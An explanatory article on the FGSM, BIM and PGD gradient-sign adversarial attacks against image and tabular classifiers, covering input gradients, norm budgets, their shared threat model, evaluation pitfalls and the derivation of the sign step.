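# FGSM, BIM and PGD: one family of gradient-sign attacks and the threat model they share

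## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are procedures for altering an input, usually an image, so that a machine-learning model that classified it correctly gets it wrong. The alteration is small, and typically a person can't see it, but the model gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The change is called the perturbation and written δ, so a clean input x becomes x + δ. Researchers use these procedures to measure how easily a model can be made to fail and to produce training data that makes it more robust.

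### From a picture to class scores

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each possible class. For a digital image, these numbers are brightness values. A grey picture h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w of them, and a colour picture has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

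Two scales for these numbers are in common use and easy to confuse. An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports its results on that scale. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second, so a change of 16 in one paper may be the same as a change of 0.063 in another.

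A neural-network classifier usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns the raw scores, or logits, into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People treat those numbers as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer. When a paper reports that a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, the softmax output for "panda" was 0.577.

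Training needs a single number for how wrong an answer is, and that number is the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image with a known right answer is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right class:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image and y its true class. The loss is 0 when the network gives the true class a probability of 100%, 0.55 at 57.7%, and 4.96 at 0.7% (with natural logarithms). Raising the loss therefore means lowering the probability of the true class. If that probability falls low enough, another class must become the most probable. But a given attack isn't guaranteed to lower it that far, and Kurakin and colleagues warn that some of the images their methods produce are still classified correctly.

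### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts, and on the input values, so it has two gradients, one for the weights and one for the input. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each weight or input value. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes an attack as holding the weights fixed and optimising over the input to make the loss as large as possible. This uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the input values, which is called the input gradient.

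A toy case shows how close the two are. Take a classifier with three input values x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and three weights w = (3, −1, 2). It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results to get 0.9, and passes the sum through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The outcome, 0.711, is the probability of the right class, and the loss is 0.34. A line of calculus gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum: −(1 − 0.711), or −0.289. From there:

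- Multiplying −0.289 by the inputs gives the gradient for the weights, (−0.058, −0.202, −0.145).
- Multiplying −0.289 by the weights gives the input gradient, (−0.867, 0.289, −0.578).

Both gradients share the factor −0.289, and in a deep network nearly all the computation would go into finding that factor. The signs of the input gradient show how an attacker could push this classifier towards failure, which is by lowering the first and third input values and raising the second.

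The gradient of the loss with respect to a 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528 derivatives, one for each input value. Estimating them one at a time, by changing each value slightly and rerunning the network to see how far the loss moves, would take more than 150,000 runs for a single gradient. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes them all together. A forward pass runs the network and stores every intermediate value. A backward pass then starts at the loss and goes back one layer at a time, using the chain rule to turn the derivatives for a layer's outputs into derivatives for its inputs. One backward pass is enough because the loss is a single number. Ordinary training skips the last multiplication, from the first layer back to the image, because training doesn't change the image. An attacker carries it out to get the derivative for every input value.

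According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a full gradient this way typically takes two to three times as many operations as evaluating the function itself, and always less than six times as many. In the survey's timings on a physics formula with 50 inputs, the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation, while nudging the inputs one by one took almost 29 times as long. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual multiple higher, at four to five. On either estimate, the multiple does not grow with the number of pixels. The backward method does need extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

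### How large is a change?

To call a perturbation small, one needs a way to measure it, and there are several. Suppose an image has only three values, and an attacker changes them by +2, −3 and +6 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that δ = (2, −3, 6). Three norms, or measures of length, give three different answers:

| Norm | Rule | Result for (2, −3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
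| L2 | square, add up, take the square root | √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute value | 6 |

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm, also called the max norm, is the size of the largest change to any single value. The norms give similar figures for three values but very different ones for a real image. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by one level gives an L1 norm of 150,528, an L2 norm of about 388, and an L-infinity norm of 1. FGSM, BIM and PGD in their usual form limit the L-infinity norm, so they can change every value in the picture, but none by much. Carlini and Wagner point out that no such norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person.

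### A slow method, then a fast one

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked an image and a wrong label, then looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses a series of gradients to estimate how the function curves. The optimiser minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They also had to search for the right weighting, and each one they tried required another optimisation for the same image.

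It was slow, but it worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They also checked that the networks were not simply fragile. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel (on a 0 to 1 scale) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The damage therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change and only secondarily on its size.

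If direction is what matters, an attacker may be able to skip the long search and use the network to compute a good direction. This is the idea behind FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) first circulated in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM computes the input gradient once and keeps only the sign of each entry, so the whole attack requires one call to backpropagation.

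The field's stock example comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added or subtracted 0.007 at each input value, following the signs of the input gradient. The result looks like the same photograph, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. GoogLeNet classified the added pattern on its own, which looks like coloured static, as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so it did not pick out a gibbon in the pattern alone.

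According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. (On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step would be 1/255, or about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs must cover a range nearly twice as wide.) In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow went further and wrote that the change is so small that it exists only in the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and leaves the published 8-bit picture unchanged. The two descriptions do not quite agree, because a change of nearly a whole step should alter at least some of the 8-bit values. On either description, the perturbation is near the limit of what an ordinary image file can record.

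### Training against the attack and scoring the result

Speed also mattered for defence. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, with some success, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged this impractical as long as each example required a slow L-BFGS search. Adversarial training, as the method is now called, repeatedly takes a batch of training images, perturbs them to raise the loss under the network's current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because the weights change every round, the previous adversarial examples are out of date and the attack has to run again, which is practical if it needs only one backward pass.

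The effect of adversarial training is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The budget, ε, is the most the attacker may change any single input value. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a maxout network (a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) on MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, a robust accuracy of 10.6%. After adversarial training with clean and adversarial loss weighted equally, the error rate fell to 17.9%, a robust accuracy of 82.1%.

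That 82.1% is a score against FGSM and doesn't show how well the network would resist other attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy when the attacker had no access to the network, but 46% against the strongest attacks tested, which used the network's own gradients. A robust accuracy figure is therefore of very little use unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

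Those stronger attacks are iterative extensions of FGSM. FGSM takes one step from the clean image, moving every input value by the full budget in the direction that the input gradient indicates will raise the loss. BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling back any value that has moved beyond the budget. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, does the same from a random starting point within the budget.

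## The shared threat model: a small bounded change to every input value

FGSM, BIM and PGD search in different ways, but they share a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model. If the claim didn't specify one, an attacker could refute it by swapping the photograph for a different one or flipping bits in the network's weights, which would reveal nothing about adversarial examples.

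### Goal, knowledge and capability

The attacker wants the classifier to make either any error or a particular one. Let C(x) be the class that the classifier gives to x, and y the true class. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as successful if C(x + δ) ≠ y, and a targeted attack as successful if C(x + δ) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker wants. FGSM, BIM and PGD all work for either goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for y*. Kurakin and colleagues made a targeted version of BIM for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Their version aims for the class that the network considers least likely, which produces more interesting mistakes, such as classifying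 a dog as an airplane.

The threat model assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the network. They know its architecture and weights, so they can run backpropagation down to the input. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The assumption is also practical, because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

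The budget ε limits the attacker's capability. The attacker receives a clean input x, which they did not choose, and may add any perturbation δ that stays within the budget and leaves x + δ a valid input. They can't change the weights or the training data, but they can feed x + δ directly into the network, with no camera or printer in between. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that all earlier work was based on this assumption of direct access.

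*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for limiting the attacker. Some limits reflect practical facts, such as the minimum and maximum of a pixel value or the attacker's wish to escape notice. Other limits make the test informative, because an attacker without limits can get past almost any defence.

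### The set of permitted changes

For input values on a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted perturbations form this set:

S(x) = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1, for every coordinate i }

The altered value xᵢ + δᵢ may lie anywhere between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). These intervals are independent, so the allowed inputs form a box, and changing one pixel by the full ε does not reduce how much the others can change. Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one pixel would leave less room for changes to the others.

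Take three values on the scale from 0 to 255, x = (3, 120, 250), with a budget of 8. The first may end up anywhere from 0 to 11, the second from 112 to 128, and the third from 242 to 255. The first and third intervals are shorter because they run into the ends of the scale. Kurakin and colleagues enforce both limits with one formula, which they apply to each value separately:

Clip(x′) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } }

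If a step takes the third value from 250 to 258, the inner part gives max{0, 242, 258} = 258. The outer part then gives min{255, 258, 258} = 255, which returns the value to the nearest end of its interval.

BIM and PGD clip after every step, so neither can return a point outside the box. Mądry and colleagues write PGD's clipping as a projection onto whatever set the threat model permits, so including the valid range in that set is enough to enforce it. FGSM's usual formula only adds or subtracts ε, which would leave the third value at 258, more than an 8-bit image can hold. Clipping the result to the valid range puts it in S(x) too.

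### One maximisation problem

Within this set, the attacker tries to solve the following problem, with the weights fixed:

maximise J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S(x)

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation because adversarial training adds an outer problem, which is to choose weights that make the maximum as small as possible. They describe FGSM as a one-step scheme for the inner problem and the iterated versions as further attempts at it. A targeted attacker works in the same box but minimises J(x + δ, y*).

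The attacker wants a wrong answer, and the loss is an imperfect proxy for one. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier is right. A loss above ln 10 (2.30) means that the true class has less than a tenth, so some other class has more and the classifier is wrong. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

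If the largest loss anywhere in S(x) is below 0.69, then S(x) is guaranteed to contain no adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues want this kind of guarantee, which would protect against every permitted attack, whoever invents it. But the largest loss is hard to find. Exact methods need a lot of computation, and the attacks search for it but may not find it.

### The set is one thing and the search another

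The threat model defines the set S(x) of allowed changes, and each attack tries points from that set. A proof that no δ in S(x) causes an error also proves that FGSM, BIM and PGD will fail with any step size, number of steps or random start, because they can only return points in S(x). One successful attack proves that some δ in S(x) does cause an error. But a failed attack shows only that the points it tried don't work. FGSM tries only one point, a corner of the box around the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so if none of them is near either end of the scale, the box has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits.

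This has misled people who were testing defences in good faith. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from one conference and got around seven. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of a network's units at random each time it runs. Its inventors had attacked it only with a single gradient step. The gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to how the network will behave on the next, so Athalye and colleagues combined the gradients from ten draws at every step and took many steps. Accuracy fell to 9% with a budget of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031. The single-step attack had missed adversarial examples that were inside the box. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that scoring a defence with one algorithm can give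 a loose bound "in the wrong direction", because the true robustness may be much lower than the score and is never higher.

The set of allowed changes always includes δ = 0, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't be higher than accuracy on clean inputs. A box with a larger ε also contains every box with a smaller one, so increasing the budget can't make the best possible attack weaker. Published results sometimes break these rules because the attack's search failed to find the most damaging change in the set.

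*An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (Davchev, Korres and colleagues, 2019) reports an example of the first kind. One network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM (88.5%) than on clean ones (87.4%), but under PGD it classified only 0.2% correctly. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, reports an example of the second kind, in which BIM sometimes succeeded less often as its budget grew. The changes that had worked with the smaller budget were still allowed, but BIM didn't find them, so conventional theory doesn't need revising, although the paper describes the result as contradicting it. Carlini and colleagues list such a fall in success rate as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

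Some papers nevertheless list the algorithms as threat models. Davchev and colleagues have a section headed "Threat models" whose two entries are FGSM and PGD. That wording makes the network above sound like a respectable mixed result, excellent under one threat model and useless under another, when its robust accuracy under the single threat model defined here is at most 0.2%. Recent papers still use the term this way. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) calls PGD with an L-infinity limit "the field-standard threat model", and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) names the same attack as its "primary threat model". An experienced reader will understand that they mean the norm and the budget, but a newcomer may conclude that a network that survives PGD is safe within the budget.

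*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which tests classifiers that read ballots, notes that PGD and APGD (a later version that adjusts its own step size) share a threat model, while the threat models of black-box attacks vary widely. Athalye and colleagues offer a carefully worded claim for defenders to copy: 90% accuracy under L-infinity distortion with ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. The claim specifies a norm, a budget and the attacker's level of knowledge, without naming an attack algorithm.

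### How much room a budget gives

The 0.031 in that claim is 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10. The same budget looks different on each scale that researchers use:

| Scale of the input values | A budget of 8 brightness levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255, or 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255, or 0.063 |

Davchev and colleagues, for example, rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and report ε = 0.0625, which they equate with 8/256 of the brightness range. A reader who assumed a 0 to 1 scale would think the attacker could change each value by twice the actual limit.

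The change to each value is small, but the changes add up. At a corner of the box, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture have moved by 0.0314, so the L2 length of the perturbation is √3072 × 0.0314, or about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to change three values from 0 to 1 (√3 is about 1.73) and leave the other 3,069 alone. The max norm limit rules this out because no single value can move by more than 0.0314.

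A budget can also be too large to give a meaningful test. Every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey. The classifier must give that grey picture some class, which is wrong for every image from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity check, because anyone who reports better accuracy than random guessing at ε = 0.5 has made a mistake. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 on the 255 scale, where 128 corresponds to just over 0.5. For their later experiments they stayed at 16 or below, where the perturbation looks like slight noise, if a person notices it at all.

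The problem can arise at budgets well below 0.5. If two images from different classes differ by at most d in every value, their average is within d/2 of both. An attacker with a budget of d/2 can therefore turn either image into the average, and the classifier is bound to be wrong about one of them. How large the budget can be before this happens depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per value, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.

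### Does computing power belong in the threat model?

A serious objection to giving the three attacks one threat model is that they can require different amounts of computation. Mądry and colleagues compare attackers who rely on gradients with the attackers of modern cryptography, who are limited to polynomial time, and say explicitly that this makes the attacker's computing power part of the attack model. Schwinn and colleagues go further and list computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and the limits on the perturbation. By that definition, an attacker who can compute only one gradient and uses FGSM seems to be a different attacker from one who can compute a thousand and uses PGD.

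The cryptographic comparison doesn't support this conclusion. A polynomial bound separates work that grows manageably with the size of the problem from work that quickly becomes infeasible. Using a thousand gradients instead of one multiplies the work by a thousand, but doesn't change how it grows with the size of the problem. Mądry and colleagues also classify attackers by the kind of information they use. Their first-order attacker uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input, however many, so FGSM, BIM and PGD are all first-order attacks.

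Carlini and colleagues write that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. If each gradient takes a hundredth of a second, 100 steps take one second and 1,000 take ten. A white-box attacker runs these steps on their own copy of the network, where nobody limits the number. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second.

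Some attackers do face real limits on effort. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, so an attacker who has to experiment on the live system gets very few attempts. Schwinn and colleagues are mainly concerned with language models, where the attacker has to search through combinations of words, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text. In settings like these, the attacker has no gradients or gets much less use out of them. An attacker who has the network and can differentiate it stops after one step only by choice of algorithm, so the argument for one shared threat model still holds.

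### What people see

The usual justification for the max norm is that a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured changes at 8/255 with LPIPS, an image distance trained to approximate human judgements. Attacked pictures were 0.067 away from the originals on average, compared with 0.006 for saving a picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the attack changed a picture about as much as a trivial crop does, and on close inspection a minority of the changes were visible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not claim that any of its perturbations are imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves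 Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to spot altered images, after showing them a picture with a budget of 8/255 as an example of heavy alteration.

Attacks with the same max-norm budget can also differ in how visible their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a study in which ten people looked at 40 pictures from four attack methods, all with a budget of 16 on the 255 scale, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method and about 30% of those from each of two others. The sample was small and the task forced people to choose half the pictures, but the gap is still large.

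Gilmer and colleagues add that the norm bound also excludes many changes that people would never see. If a photograph moves sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but wherever a black edge meets a white background, some values go from 0 to 1, which is 32 times the usual budget. Mądry and colleagues accept the general point and call better measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research.

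### What attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues object more fundamentally that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the audience will put up with it. Spammers create their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, and found no compelling case.

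Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks outside this threat model on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for MNIST digits with a max-norm budget of 0.3. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken the network within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels without limit but left the digit plainly readable, accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew lines across the image at random angles, which required no knowledge of the network and caused a mistake after a median of six tries. Even among norm-bounded attacks, robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) makes this point about ballot classifiers and treats as an open question which norm gives the most effective attack once the ballot is printed.

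An even simpler attacker makes no change at all and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences raise the error rate on clean images, which makes a defended model more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one. In a separate subsection, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of this. He argues that the amount of input space where a model errs is usually irrelevant, and that security depends partly on how easily an attacker can find the errors. The points that FGSM produces take up zero volume, but for most undefended models they contain an error with very high probability, and anyone can compute them.

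Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Mądry, concede that the norm-limited threat model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats perfectly. They defend it partly because it is precise, so people can test claims against it. They also argue that a model that isn't robust within the norm limit almost certainly isn't robust against realistic attackers either, although robustness within the limit doesn't guarantee robustness against those attackers.

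The first argument is good, and the many weak defences that researchers exposed are evidence for it, because each came with a claim definite enough to refute. The second argument works provided that the real attacker can make every change in the box and others too, because then any adversarial example in the box is also available to them. This is roughly true for someone who uploads image files. It is less clear for someone who must go through a printer and a camera, and so loses control of individual pixels. For tables of data it is often false.

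### Tables instead of pictures

Banks, insurers and network operators mostly classify records, which are rows of a table with fields such as income, account age or the number of packets in a connection. FGSM and PGD can run on these records as long as the model is a neural network, but it is unclear what the box of allowed changes means for such fields.

A single budget for all fields makes sense for pixels, which share a scale, but not for fields in different units, such as dollars and years, so researchers usually divide each field by its standard deviation first. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), a study of security classifiers, uses budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations. This works poorly for a yes-or-no field, stored as 0 or 1. If the field is 1 in half of all records, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the attacker may move it by up to 0.15, to values that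 no real record has. Flipping the field is the only realistic change, but the budget rules it out because a flip takes two standard deviations, or more if the split is uneven. One of the study's datasets describes web addresses with 48 fields that take only two or three values each, so the problem does arise in practice.

Fields also depend on one another. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the number of packets in a network connection constrains the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two independently can produce a record that no real connection would generate. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows FGSM examples drifting visibly away from the distribution of the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. A literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), says that automated systems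 or human experts often catch such records easily. A small max norm therefore doesn't ensure a plausible input in tabular data, and an adversarial example in the box may be one that no attacker could submit. The box also excludes some realistic attacks, because a fraudster who can lie freely about one field can change it by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

Some of this can be fixed within the same threat model. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacks a credit-scoring network with a budget of 0.05 in normalised units, and adds a projection that keeps each field within its valid range and locks those an applicant can't change, such as date of birth. Locking a field shrinks its interval to a single point. The permitted set is still a box, so the three attacks need only slightly different clipping. Baviskar measured the damage by AUROC, the chance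 that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. AUROC fell from 0.735 to about 0.658, and FGSM and PGD were almost equally effective.

Rules that tie several fields together are harder to satisfy, and Baviskar's constraints mostly leave them out. If total debt must equal the sum of a customer's loans, clipping each field separately can keep every number within its own limits but still leave the total wrong. The permitted set is no longer a box, so an attacker needs a different projection, or perhaps a different method, to stay inside it.

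Many classifiers for tables are not neural networks. XGBoost, a popular method that Rajhans and Khawarev tested, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree only compares fields with thresholds, so a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Even if an attacker knew every threshold in the model, FGSM would usually return the record unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. The three attacks therefore need gradients that exist and are nonzero, in addition to white-box access.

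Rajhans and Khawarev show how easily one could mistake this for robustness. On the web-address data, they attacked XGBoost under the same max-norm limit with ZOO, which estimates gradients by nudging one field at a time, and with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The model's accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3, was 0.98 under ZOO, almost the same as on clean records, and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO used 980 queries per record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, they raised ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200, and the model's score did not change.

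## Why the attacks use the sign of the gradient

Finding the largest loss in the box S(x) is hard, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the clean input and maximises that instead. This easier problem has an exact solution, which depends on the gradient only through its sign.

### Maximising a linear function over a box

Write g for the input gradient at the clean input x, with one entry gᵢ for each input value. For a small perturbation δ,

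J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The clean loss J(x, y) is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible.

Leave the ends of the brightness scale aside for a moment, so that the only limit is |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Each δᵢ appears in one product and has its own interval, which means that the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is zero, every choice is equally good, and by convention δᵢ stays at 0. The product comes to ε|gᵢ| each time, so

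δ = ε sign(g) and g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

No other perturbation within the budget gives a larger g·δ. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Adding this δ to the clean input gives the FGSM formula, in which ∇ₓJ is another way to write the input gradient:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues cover the derivation in one sentence, and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) spells out the linear problem behind it. A targeted attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for y*.

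The sizes of the gᵢ don't affect the best step, because every pixel can change by up to ε, whatever its derivative. After clipping to the valid brightness range, each pixel has still moved as far as allowed in the direction that increases g·δ, so the clipped sign step still maximises g·δ over S(x), though the gain is smaller than ε‖g‖₁.

The linear function is an approximation. For a smooth loss, its error is second-order, meaning that it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε². For the toy classifier with input gradient (−0.867, 0.289, −0.578), the predicted rise in loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.173 and the actual rise is 0.213, an error of 0.040. At ε = 0.05, the predicted rise is 0.087 and the actual rise is 0.096, so halving ε cuts the error to about a quarter. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) prove a version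 for whole datasets. To within terms of order ε², training on one-step adversarial examples is the same as adding ε times the average size of the input gradient to the ordinary loss.

The second-order error can be large even when ε is tiny. In the toy classifier, it depends on how far the attack moves the weighted sum, and with 150,528 inputs, a tiny change to each can move the sum a long way. Many networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off, and the ε² estimate doesn't hold across the jump. For these reasons, the sign step, which solves the linear problem exactly, only approximately solves the attacker's real problem.

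### An example with four inputs

Take a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and a constant b. It answers +1 if w·x + b is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is y(w·x + b), where y is the true label, +1 or −1, and it is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose y = +1, the margin is 1 and the budget is 0.3.

Raising the loss here means lowering the margin, so the sign step moves each input by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. An attacker who follows the gradient itself, rather than only its signs, has to scale it down until its largest entry is 0.3 in magnitude to stay within the box.

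| Weight | Sign step | Effect on margin | Scaled gradient | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| −1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.075 | −0.0375 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.15 | +0.075 | −0.0375 |
| Total | | −1.2 | | −0.825 |

The sign step lowers the margin from 1 to −0.2, so the classifier gives the wrong label, while the scaled gradient lowers it only to 0.175 and the label stays correct. Both attackers change the first input by the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from the other three inputs, where the scaled gradient leaves at least half of the allowance unused.

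### Which direction is steepest?

People often learn that the gradient is the direction of steepest ascent. This is true if they measure the length of a step as straight-line distance, the L2 norm. If they measure it some other way, the steepest direction is usually different:

| Limit on δ | Best step for a linear function | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most ε | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2 norm at most ε | ε g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
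| L1 norm at most ε | the whole of ε on the input with the largest \|gᵢ\| | ε‖g‖∞ |

The norm of g in the last column is the dual of the norm that limits δ. By definition, it is the largest value that g·δ can reach when δ has length 1. The L1 norm and the max norm are each other's duals, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives a formula for the best step under any Lp norm. The step's entries are proportional to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1), where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the L2 norm, p and q are both 2, so the exponent is 1 and the step is the gradient itself, up to scale. For the max norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the exponent is 0. Then |gᵢ|^(q−1) is 1 for every nonzero gᵢ, and only the sign remains.

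The L1 answer can work. Shaham and colleagues used it on a network that classified 99.09% of MNIST test digits correctly, and found that changing a single pixel made the network misclassify some digits.

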